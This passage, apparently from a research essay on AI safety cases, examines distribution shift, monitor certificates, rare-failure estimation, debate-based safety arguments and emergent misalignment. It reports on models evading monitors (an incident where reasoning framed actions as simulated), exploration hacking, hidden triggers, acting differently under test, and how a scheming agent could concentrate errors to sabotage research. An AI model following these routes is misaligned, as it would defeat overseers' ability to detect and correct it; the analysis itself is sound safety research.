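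A preference for few features would favor "be moral" over its rival, which needs one more feature, but it would also favor the monitor's "delete" shortcut, which needs only one. In the log, "contains the word 'delete'" and "destroys data" nearly always occurred together. If agents start to destroy data in other ways, the joint distribution of the two features changes and the guarantee no longer applies, even if each feature is as common as before. To rely on the theorem, an auditor would have to know which features the monitor uses and which ones make a command destructive. A causal explanation would have given the engineers much the same information.

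### Detecting the unfamiliar and asking for help

Plaut assumes that distribution shift will happen and that the training data often can't determine the right response. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear counter and then finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are consistent with everything the robot has seen. He argues that training on every possible scenario is impossible in a changing world and that constant human supervision is too slow and expensive. He proposes that an agent should recognize when it is in unfamiliar territory, ask for help, and do something safe until help arrives.

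His group tested this in CoinRun. The agent could hand control to a mentor at any point for the rest of the level, and the researchers compared methods for deciding when to do so. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than picking levels at random. Plaut suspects that a small yellow coin in a new place is a subtler change than the ones those methods were built to detect. One of the two best methods handed over control when the agent's most probable action had a low probability. The other did so with a fixed probability at every time step, so an agent that was making no progress would eventually get help.

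The second method works only because running to the wrong wall does no harm, as Plaut acknowledges. That condition doesn't hold for the monitor, since a command that wipes the backups may do its damage at once. If detection were reliable, though, engineers following his proposal would need certificates only for familiar commands, and people would decide the rest.

A misaligned agent might avoid asking for help. Plaut accepts this and says he intends the method as part of alignment training rather than as a way to catch a misaligned system after release. The agent should be uncertain about its objective and so have a reason to ask. But an agent learns when to ask from its training, and the rules "ask when unsure" and "ask when unsure while being trained" produce the same behavior on every training example. The proposal is therefore most convincing for systems that fail through ignorance.

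### Counting mistakes without a distribution

Online learning theory drops the i.i.d. assumption. Cases arrive one at a time in any order, even an order chosen by an adversary. The learner predicts, finds out the right answer, and adjusts. The theory bounds the total number of mistakes rather than the error rate.

Such limits can be small. Suppose one of a million candidate rules is correct, and the learner always goes with the majority of the rules that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner can make at most 19 mistakes, however long the sequence. The best achievable limit for a given set of rules is its Littlestone dimension, the depth of the largest branching tree of questions in which every possible sequence of yes-or-no answers agrees with some rule in the set.

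Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, ask whether such a limit could predict how often a language model will answer a forbidden request unsafely. They treat each safe response as a rule about which tokens belong in it, and the model as an online learner that builds its response token by token. The smallest possible number of mistakes in the worst case is then the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses. Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor, under a standard assumption about computational hardness. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that alignment is unlikely to be predictable in this way. They also see an advantage, because attackers without access to the safe responses would find it just as hard to predict how to break a model's alignment.

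The argument makes the strong assumptions that a safe response is among those the model can generate and that an actual language model resembles the learner in the theory. The hardness result also concerns the worst case over all sets of rules, so it doesn't show that the dimension is hard to estimate for any particular model. A safety case needs only an upper bound on the dimension rather than a close approximation, and the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules is an upper bound that is easy to calculate.

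The method has a more basic weakness as support for a safety case. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the best possible learner would make in the worst case, and a real model may make many more. Even a valid limit of 19 mistakes would not show when the mistakes will happen or how bad they will be. Someone must also tell the learner the right answer after every case, and the server company can do this more easily for a wrongly blocked command than for wiped backups.

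### What a certificate can still support

Defenders of certificates can accept all of this and reply that engineers don't certify machines for every use. A company can restrict what the system may do, watch for changes, and issue a new certificate when the old one no longer applies.

Restriction works well when the company controls the inputs. Suppose the server company accepts only command types that were common in the log, and no type becomes more than three times as common as it was there. If the commands within each type also stay the same, W is at most 3, and a certificate of 0.1% on the training distribution guarantees at most 0.3% in deployment. The narrow, certified students of Zhu and colleagues could be useful in such a setting.

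The weak point is the assumption that commands of the same type are alike. A filename or date inside an approved command could change the monitor's output, and dates after training had zero probability in the training distribution. Taken literally, W is therefore infinite for any system whose input includes the current date. Engineers can remove dates and usernames from the monitor's input, because its rule can't depend on information it doesn't receive. They can't do the same for a general-purpose assistant without making it useless. One suggestion is to train such systems on a broader range of situations, but a commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* objected that it is unclear which dimensions of text to broaden, or how to measure whether a text is outside the training distribution.

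Shift is easiest to detect when the change is frequent and visible. In the earlier example, about 1,000 backup commands would arrive on the first day, and a simple count by type would reveal them. Shift is harder to detect when the system itself produces or describes it. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. With the reasoning hidden, it flagged about 50%. Newer monitors, built to block attempts to escape a test environment, caught the behavior reliably. A company that watches for shift should therefore look at what its agents do and give little weight to their explanations.

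Recertification has an advantage over testing before release because it uses a random sample of last week's real commands. The sample comes from the deployment distribution, so the engineers don't have to worry about whether the test was realistic or whether the model could detect that it was being tested. With 5,000 labeled commands, they would know last week's error rate to within 1.7 percentage points.

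But they would know it only for last week. Barzdukas and colleagues built a second model that was given a year, from 2024 to 2027, with each task. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved its performance on those tasks but left it doing poorly on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks fixed its performance on those but didn't improve it on the 2027 tasks. Recertifying this model every year would have produced certificates that were true when issued but did not hold for the following year. The model was built to behave this way, and an ordinary one would probably carry over more of what it learned. Still, recertification protects a company only if conditions change slowly compared with the time it takes to collect labels, and if the company can tolerate the errors made in between. Online training, in which developers keep retraining a system on cases from its use, has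 the same two requirements.

The reply therefore holds for narrow systems with controlled inputs, gradual change and tolerable mistakes. It is weakest for general-purpose agents that act for hours on live systems, and for any model that might be behaving well because someone is checking.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Developers could test the reply by publishing a certificate for each of many systems before release, along with the restrictions on its use and an estimate of W. Every month, independent reviewers would label a random sample of real cases and check whether the deployment error rate had stayed below W·ε. If it nearly always did, including for agents on long tasks, distribution shift would be a manageable engineering problem within those restrictions. If agents often exceeded the limit while simple classifiers stayed within it, the cause would be the way agents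 change their own circumstances.

To measure how much a model's behavior depends on being tested, researchers could compare real episodes with close copies of them run as tests. A consistent difference in how often the model misbehaves would replace what is now a guess with a measurement. Researchers could then check whether intervening inside the model removes the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which changing a model's internal activity reduced its test-specific behavior and made its outputs more like those in deployment.

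A third experiment could use models with planted flaws, like those of Barzdukas and colleagues. One team would train a set of models, half of which would fail under a hidden condition that never occurs in training. A second team would try to identify the flawed models and the condition under which they fail. It couldn't do this from outputs on the training distribution, so it would have to use the training records or the models' internals, or happen to choose the right test. If the second team succeeded regularly, and also found flaws that nobody had planted, developers could add its method to a certificate as grounds for expecting good behavior outside the training distribution.

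## From an error rate to a risk threshold

Even if the server company's commands never changed, so that the monitor's certificate stayed valid for years, the company would still have to work out the risk of losing backups from the monitor's error rate. Its risk threshold might be a 1% chance per year that an agent's command destroys customer data. The agents issue about 36.5 million commands a year, so the monitor could let through no more than one disastrous command in 3.65 billion, while its certificate allows errors on one command in 25.

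The company could try to relate the error rate to the risk threshold by estimating what share of errors are disastrous. At an error rate of 4%, a share of one in a million means about three disasters every two years, while a share of one in a billion means about one every 700 years. The certificate gives no reason to prefer either share.

The engineers could instead count only disasters as errors and certify the disaster rate directly, which the bound of Zhu and colleagues allows. They would then have difficulty getting enough cases.

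### How many trials a rare failure takes

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is about e^(−pn). This falls below 5% when n reaches 3/p. So 3/p trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p. If one failure occurs, the same conclusion requires about 4.7/p trials in total.

The number of cases depends heavily on the method. For a failure rate of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and a model with a 6,000-bit description where the description matters, the figures are:

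| Evidence | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Held-out test with no failures | 30,000 |
| Compression bound, no failures on the training data | About 4 × 10⁷ |
| General compression bound, penalty reduced to 10⁻⁴ | About 2 × 10¹¹ |

With no training failures, the compression bound requires about 4,180/p cases instead of 3/p, because it has to hold for every model that training could have chosen. The general bound requires 4,180/(2p²), because it also has to allow for models that fail often, whose measured failure rates vary much more between samples than rates close to zero.

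Even the easiest of these results to obtain would be little use to a large developer. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ means 100,000 failures a day. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the American aviation standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight for a single plane. At that request volume, an AI system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per request would still fail about once a day.

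Testing alone can't close this gap. To show that a system will fail less than once on average over a deployment of N uses, a developer needs 3N trials without a failure. Showing that the system meets the server company's stricter threshold would take about 11 billion labeled commands, or 300 years of the company's traffic.

Aircraft makers don't fly three billion test hours either. Campos and colleagues explain that aviation and nuclear power instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which traces how smaller failures could combine to cause an accident. If three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses, and fail independently, all three will fail together once in a billion. Testing each one takes only about 3,000 trials without a failure. The server company could combine its monitor with a delay before deletions and a copy of the data at another site. But unlike a mechanical fault, an agent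 trying to destroy the data might wait to act until all the safeguards are down at once.

### Risk thresholds in 2026

Aviation also has regulators who decide how much risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues argue that AI needs the same, but in early 2025 they found no AI developer that had explicitly set a limit of its own. They suggest wording such as "no more than a 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The Frontier Model Forum, which had pointed to the lack of data, also warned that setting such limits would require many parties to have difficult discussions about values.

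Capability thresholds are easier to apply, but most are not numerical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a fairly precise figure in only one of Anthropic's thresholds, the one on accelerating AI research, and found no indication of how the company would measure it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds that all companies could share. For cyberattacks, it multiplies attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would have occurred without AI. The paper estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to reduce this to $1 billion, a reference point from a Californian law.

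These figures are illustrative. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the parameters themselves, and the total scales with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also left out how AI helps defenders. They are confident only that the total for public access exceeds the $1 billion mark, which holds across that whole range.

Their proposed cyber threshold therefore doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model crosses it when its rate of completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network is distinguishable from zero, within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of this interval to be above zero so that one noisy result can't push a model over the threshold. But under their formula, a single success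 is always enough, however many attempts fail. Ten failures in ten attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet defend a numerical threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that experts' estimates can't be checked against outcomes. For automated AI research, the group proposes a threshold of progress at least five times faster than the previous trend for at least three months. A developer could confirm that a model had crossed this threshold only after the acceleration had happened.

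*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds unresolved problems at every stage of risk management, from setting risk criteria to estimating severity and likelihood and deciding which risks to accept. Generalization theory could help estimate likelihood, but it can't determine how much risk people should accept.

### Estimating failures nobody has seen

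Since nobody can run billions of trials for every dangerous failure, some researchers try to estimate rare failure rates from much smaller samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a small version of this problem. They estimated how often random input of a certain type would make language models with one, two and four layers choose a particular token. They picked tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

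Importance sampling extrapolates from failures that a search can find. Suppose the monitor fails on a fifth of the commands that change backup settings, and one command in a million is of this type. The engineers could draw 1,000 test commands from a source in which half are of this type and see about 100 failures. Commands of this type are 500,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so the engineers divide the measured failure rate of 10% by 500,000 and get the correct rate, one failure in five million commands. But if the monitor also fails on a type of command that the search missed, the estimate will be too low.

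Activation extrapolation starts from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and doesn't need an example of the failure. Suppose a failure occurs only when two internal quantities are both unusually high, and each is high on one input in 10,000. In 65,000 samples, the engineers would see each high value six or seven times, but probably never both at once. If the two vary independently, the failure rate is one in 100 million. The main method of this kind splits each recorded activation into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

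Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because some failures may be impossible to find by search. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

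Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out a weakness in this comparison. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring formula can't handle. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

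Parulekar and Liu also explain that activation extrapolation tends to overestimate because the two parts it makes uncorrelated can still depend on each other. Their own method raises a cutoff in steps and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each step given the previous one. If one in ten activations that reach a step also reach the next, eight steps give a probability of 10⁻⁸. This method was clearly more accurate in two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing a method according to how harmful each kind of error would be. In a safety case, underestimates are usually worse.

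All these experiments concern single tokens in very small models. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behavior people worry about involves long outputs or a series of actions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied larger models and extrapolated from near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone repeats it thousands of times. The share of attempts in which the model complies is the request's elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests grows predictably with the size of the set.

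In an invented example, the highest probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 requests and one in a thousand (10⁻³) among 1,000 requests, so the exponent has halved from 6 to 3. The method assumes that the exponent will keep shrinking by the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests, which gives a highest probability of about 3% among 10,000 requests and 18% among 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in one test set.

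Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using at most 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the misses tended to be large. The method also assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests a day would mean extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, and they report success across at most three.

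A hidden trigger would defeat this method even without distribution shift. If a model complies only when a request contains a certain phrase, and otherwise never comes close, the test set contains no near misses to extrapolate from. The UK AI Security Institute's *Probabilistic Methods* lists estimating such low probabilities as an open problem, because a system trying to evade human supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision is sure to fail. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real situation at least a tiny probability. That would make the ratio of deployment to test probability finite, but the estimate would have to be accurate for extraordinarily rare events.

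### A safety case built on debate

Another approach is to accept a modest error rate and limit the harm the errors can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger is sabotage, for example through false results. The agent works in a sealed datacenter for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacenter.

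The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge or a model of one decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that honesty becomes the best strategy because a capable opponent would expose a lie. The safety case then rests on four claims:

| Claim | What it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | An explanation of what training produced | Showing that the model did not hold back |
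| A system that plays this well errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | A numerical guarantee | Flaws in the debate rules and in human judgment |
| In use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε | A numerical guarantee that survives distribution shift | Depends on retraining after errors |
| Errors at this rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | An analysis of possible attacks and, when stakes are high, an explanation of where errors fall | Coordinated errors |

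Debaters play nearly as well as possible when neither could earn much more reward with a different policy. Ranking known policies helps to check this, but the model may have avoided trying the best policy, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. For example, a model might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its reward would level off during training just as it would if there were nothing left to learn. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to understand why training stopped improving the model.

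Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for the cause. One is to continue training one debater against a frozen copy of the other and see whether the frozen one starts to lose. Another is to use susceptibilities from singular learning theory to look for training data that would change the reward unusually strongly. None of these methods gives a reliable guarantee yet, which Buhl and colleagues describe as a major gap.

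The limit ε′ on the error rate is an unusual certificate because it comes from a proof about incentives instead of a sample of test cases. The proof would compare the debate with a procedure that examines every argument and counterargument, and so needs too much computation to run in practice. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

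Either step could fail. A dishonest debater might use an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer form of debate will make this a losing strategy, but that form works only if small changes in the debaters' probability estimates don't change the final answer. Human judges may also make systematic mistakes, which don't average out during training as random ones do, and the model learns to exploit them. The UK AI Security Institute, where all four researchers worked, has considered debates that would report uncertainty when an unknown set of wrong human judgments could reverse the answer.

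The company continues to train the model during deployment to keep its error rate below ε. It uses debate to evaluate every action and updates the model at regular intervals. Like all online training, this works only if the company can tolerate the errors made between updates.

### What makes a setting low-stakes

Buhl and colleagues define a low-stakes setting in terms of ρ, the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k, the number of decisions between one update and the next. A setting is low-stakes if ρk, the largest possible loss before the next update, is small compared with the total value at stake.

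With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a fully aligned system, is then at most a constant multiple of ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). This limit is called a regret bound. Because it grows with the square root of T, the average loss per decision shrinks over time.

If the constant is 1, a bad decision costs at most $100, and the company updates the model every 100 decisions, then the bound over a million decisions is $100 × 100 × 1,000, or $10 million, which is $10 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the bound is $100 million, or $1 per decision.

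With an imperfect objective that misjudges a fraction ε′ of cases, the bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The added term grows in proportion to T, so the bound on average loss no longer shrinks to zero. If the worst mistake costs $100 and ε′ is 0.1%, the bound never falls below ten cents per decision, however long the training continues. That may be acceptable at those stakes.

Now suppose that one decision can destroy $50 million of customer data. With the same update interval, the bound over a million decisions is $5 trillion. The claim about tolerable errors fails by definition in a high-stakes setting, where a few errors are enough for an unacceptable outcome. The claim that the error rate stays low also fails, because the company can't rely on updates that come after the damage. It would have to show in advance that the model won't behave differently in use, which brings back the problem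 of distribution shift.

Buhl and colleagues suggest moving the checks earlier, so that the agent proposes several actions and debate evaluates them before the agent carries one out. They also want the company to accept the agent's research paper only if it passes several debates in a row. If each debate missed a false paper 10% of the time, independently of the others, six debates would let through only one false paper in a million. But a paper that exploits a blind spot shared by all the judges could pass all six.

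### When the system chooses where to err

Standard learning theory treats the failures in the ε fraction as random draws from the distribution. The UK AI Security Institute warns that the worst case for safety is a capable model that strategically controls which inputs it fails on. Buhl and colleagues partly allow for this by assuming that every error does as much harm as possible. They then ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would require, a number they call Z, and argue that the agent can't take that many in one run.

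Whether it can depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. Suppose Z is 10 and the agent takes 2,000 actions per run with an ε of 0.1%, so it averages two errors per run. If errors occur independently, about one run in 21,500 will have ten or more. At two runs a day, that is about once every 29 years.

An agent that chooses when to make errors could make none in four runs out of five and ten in the fifth. It would still average two errors per run, so its measured ε would still be 0.1%, but it would sabotage a paper every two or three days. No other way of distributing the errors with the same average could sabotage papers more often, because the share of runs with at least Z errors can't exceed the average number of errors per run divided by Z. To bring this worst-case share down to one in a million, ε would have to be 5 in a billion.

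The claim about tolerable errors is therefore much easier to defend if ε limits the errors in every run, not just the average over many runs. Frequent updates could help if they caught the first few bad actions in time. Resetting the datacenter stops the agent from spreading its sabotage across several runs, though Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. None of this helps in a high-stakes setting, where one bad action is enough to cause disaster. Even random errors at this rate would cause disaster in 86% of runs.

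Buhl and colleagues also think that if a developer could prove that a system errs in at most a fraction ε of cases, people should give significant weight to the possibility that it is fully aligned, or at least not badly misaligned. Perhaps human judges also miss serious errors less often than minor ones. Either would make the remaining errors mostly harmless. But these are claims about what the system learned and why it errs, so they need a causal explanation.

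### How confidence adds up

A decision-maker also has to judge how likely the whole argument is to be right. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound. They then give each basic claim a probability and combine the probabilities in one of two ways.

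The product rule multiplies the probabilities of the claims. If the four claims in the debate case were independent and each had a probability of 95%, the whole case would have a probability of 81%. The sum-of-doubts rule adds the four 5% doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a probability of at least 80%. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the sum-of-doubts rule doesn't need it, because the chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the individual chances.

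Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on an argument from a safety case about cyberattacks. The argument was that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. With illustrative probabilities for the argument's seven components, the product rule gave an overall probability of 20% and the sum of doubts gave zero. To reach 95% overall, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%, and these seven components cover only part of the full case.

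Confidence in an argument is also different from the risk the argument allows. Suppose assessors are 95% confident in a safety case in which the estimated chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If the case is wrong, the chance might be one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in 20,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong. Proving a smaller failure rate under the same assumptions would hardly change this figure.

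Critics can fairly call such numbers falsely precise. Experts must guess many of the probabilities, and claims in a safety case often depend on the same staff, budget or data. Barrett and colleagues note that a more thorough case can get a lower score just because it lists more claims. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, which adds another subjective judgment. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise caution with the absolute values and recommend the method mainly for less critical systems.

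The numbers are still useful as a ranking, for deciding which doubt to investigate first or which of two arguments is stronger. Independent arguments for the same conclusion could also raise confidence. Two arguments that each have a 10% chance of being wrong would both be wrong only 1% of the time, provided no single mistake undermines both.

### Testing whether error rates can support a threshold

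Developers could check the estimation methods on rare, harmless outputs. Before releasing a model, they would publish estimates for many such outputs, then count how often each one occurs in use. At a billion requests a day, an output with a probability of 10⁻⁸ would appear about ten times a day, so they could check its estimate quickly. The test should include outputs whose triggers another team has planted so that the model shows no near misses. If the estimates were usually within a factor of ten of the observed rates, including those for planted triggers, a safety case could reasonably use the same methods for failures that must never occur. If the methods worked only for outputs with near misses, a low estimate would be weak evidence about a system that hides its failures.

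A separate experiment could measure how much harm a model can do by choosing where it errs. Researchers would train an agent to do as much damage as possible in a simulated company while keeping its average error rate below ε, then compare the damage with that done by ordinary agents with the same error rate. If the difference were small under realistic monitoring, developers could use the average with a safety margin. If the damage differed by a factor of thousands, as in the example of the sabotaged papers, a claim about catastrophe would need evidence about the model's reasons for erring.

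Researchers could also test whether judges catch the most serious errors. They could plant errors of different severity in debates, train the debaters to hide the worst ones, and record how often judges miss each kind. If the miss rate still fell steeply with severity, expected harm could be bounded well below ε times the worst possible loss.

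## Have explanations predicted behavior in untested situations?

A developer who claims that a model's remaining errors are harmless, or that the model will behave in use as it did in tests, eventually has to explain what training produced. People can explain almost any behavior after seeing it, so the relevant evidence for assurance is how well explanations have predicted behavior when people committed to them beforehand.

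### What a good prediction would look like

The researcher who studied the server company's monitor correctly predicted that it would let a command overwrite the backups, but one correct prediction isn't much evidence. If the monitor lets through half of all unfamiliar destructive commands, someone with no theory who always predicts a failure will be right half the time. Ten correct predictions in a row would be stronger evidence, because luck would produce them only once in 1,024 attempts. They would count for more if she had also named some unfamiliar commands that the monitor would block.

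She should also show that she has the right cause. If the destructive commands in the log were unusually long, the monitor may have learned to block long commands instead. She could add the word "delete" to harmless commands and see whether the monitor starts to block them. She could then retrain it on a log in which many destructive commands use other words. If the retrained monitor still passes the command that overwrites the backups, her explanation was wrong or incomplete, even if her predictions were accurate.

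Correct predictions without a successful intervention may rest on a correlation that breaks in the next new situation. A successful intervention identifies something that can change the behavior, but doesn't show what the model will do without it. Language models that have learned that A is B often fail to infer that B is A. AISI, which criticized post-hoc explanations, mentions this "reversal curse" as a failure that researchers don't yet understand in terms of training or inductive bias.

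### A general solution that didn't last

The experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite to support their hypothesis about training is small enough to examine closely. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on number puzzles. Each puzzle has 16 inputs, each a list of eight numbers. The output for each input is a weighted sum of its eight numbers plus some noise. The weights stay the same throughout a puzzle, and the transformer has to predict each output from its input and the earlier input-output pairs. During training, each puzzle's weights came from a fixed list of M sets of weights.

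A network can solve these puzzles by estimating the weights from the pairs so far, roughly by ridge regression, or by memorizing the list and working out which entry the puzzle uses. With eight unknown weights, the first method needs about eight pairs to determine them, while a network that has memorized a list of 16 entries can often identify the right one after two or three. Memorizing therefore gives a lower error on the training puzzles, but it fails on weights that aren't on the list, while the first method works for any weights.

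With very short lists, the networks went straight to memorizing. With 16 to 128 entries, they first came close to the general method and then moved on to memorizing, so their error on new weights fell and then rose. With 362 entries or more, they learned the general method and kept it.

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour using the tradeoff between loss and complexity in singular learning theory. The memorizing solution is more accurate, so training should eventually arrive at it. But a longer list makes that solution more complex and reduces its advantage in accuracy, so the simpler general solution should last longer.

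Much of this explained known facts, since other researchers had reported the detour in 2024 and the threshold for long lists in 2023. Measuring the local learning coefficient was a riskier test. If the explanation is right, the memorizing solution's coefficient should grow with the length of the list and overtake the general solution's at about the length where the detours begin. The estimates agreed, except that the memorizing solution's coefficient stopped growing above 32 entries. This surprised Carroll and colleagues, who suspect that the networks had not fully memorized the longer lists.

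In the Bayesian theory, the more accurate solution always wins given enough data, so the theory also predicted that every network would eventually leave the general method, but the networks with long lists never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including too little training, too little capacity, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but reach no firm conclusion. On other tasks, networks sometimes move the opposite way, from memorizing to a simpler general solution with the same loss, which researchers call grokking. The theory can account for this only by including the smaller terms that its main formula drops. Until someone can calculate those terms in advance, it will be easier to fit the theory to either direction afterwards than to predict which way a new network will move.

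The experiment also only partly isolates the cause. Lengthening the list changed the networks' behavior as expected, but it changes both the complexity of memorizing and its advantage in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from complexity. Still, a theory of training roughly predicted a measured quantity in a case where the solution with the better training score did worse on new puzzles. A safety team would want that kind of warning about a large model.

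### A surprise in language models

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning language models to write code with security holes made them misbehave on questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the discovery was an accident and that existing accounts of training did not explain the effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. If the server company had fine-tuned its agents on insecure old scripts, it would have expected only insecure scripts.

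Soligo, Turner and colleagues soon offered an explanation. As Li and colleagues summarize it, they argue that models learn broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one task. If so, this would resemble the shortcut problem in the monitor, because the data require only bad financial advice but giving bad advice about everything is easier to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong candidate, which fits the argument but doesn't prove that no such model exists.

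A good explanation should also help predict which narrow lessons will spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that, in an artificial world of six tasks across five domains, misalignment spread further from tasks the model had originally learned well. This is promising because researchers can measure how well a model has learned a task before any harmful training, but six tasks are too few to establish a rule.

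Li and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would bring out the misbehavior. For each of 822 everyday prompts that leave room for a harmful answer, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. After the harmful fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more malicious answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

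Anyone could compute these distances before the harmful training. The reported correlations somewhat overstate how well the method works, since Li and colleagues show the layer that worked best, though many other layers gave the same pattern. They also averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that activity before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. But the distances predict only where misalignment will be worst if it occurs. No one could have used them in 2024 to predict that training on insecure code causes misalignment.

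Li and colleagues also changed a supposed cause. They suspected that misalignment from bad advice spreads so well because everyday questions have the same format as the advice, so they rewrote bad medical advice as small computer functions with the same content. Such format changes cut the misalignment by 52.5% on average. When they paraphrased the test questions or added random tokens to them, distance no longer predicted how the answers would change. A more elaborate measure did predict this, but fitting it requires scores from a model that is already misaligned, so it can't provide a warning before training.

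A popular rival explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including villains, and that harmful fine-tuning makes the model act like a villain. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, intervened on internal features related to traits such as sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The second result is stronger evidence because there may be many ways to make a model misbehave, but if adjusting one feature reverses the misalignment, the misalignment probably arises through that feature.

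Li and colleagues doubt that the model's whole character changes. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, its malice showed no relation to distance, unlike the malice that fine-tuning produced. They also tested an earlier claim that models misaligned by different datasets share nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their internal activity. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found with insecure code increased the misalignment, so a safety team that tried to repair the model this way would have made it worse. Vetter and colleagues may also be right, since a feature could still produce the misbehavior in some situations without controlling the model in all of them.

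Some of the findings that need explaining are themselves unreliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few good examples cured a misaligned model almost at once, but the apparent cure turned out to depend largely on the lengths of the training responses. With the lengths evened out, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still described the cause of the broad effect as an open question, partly because differences between experiments make it impossible to test the explanations against one another.

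### Teaching a model why

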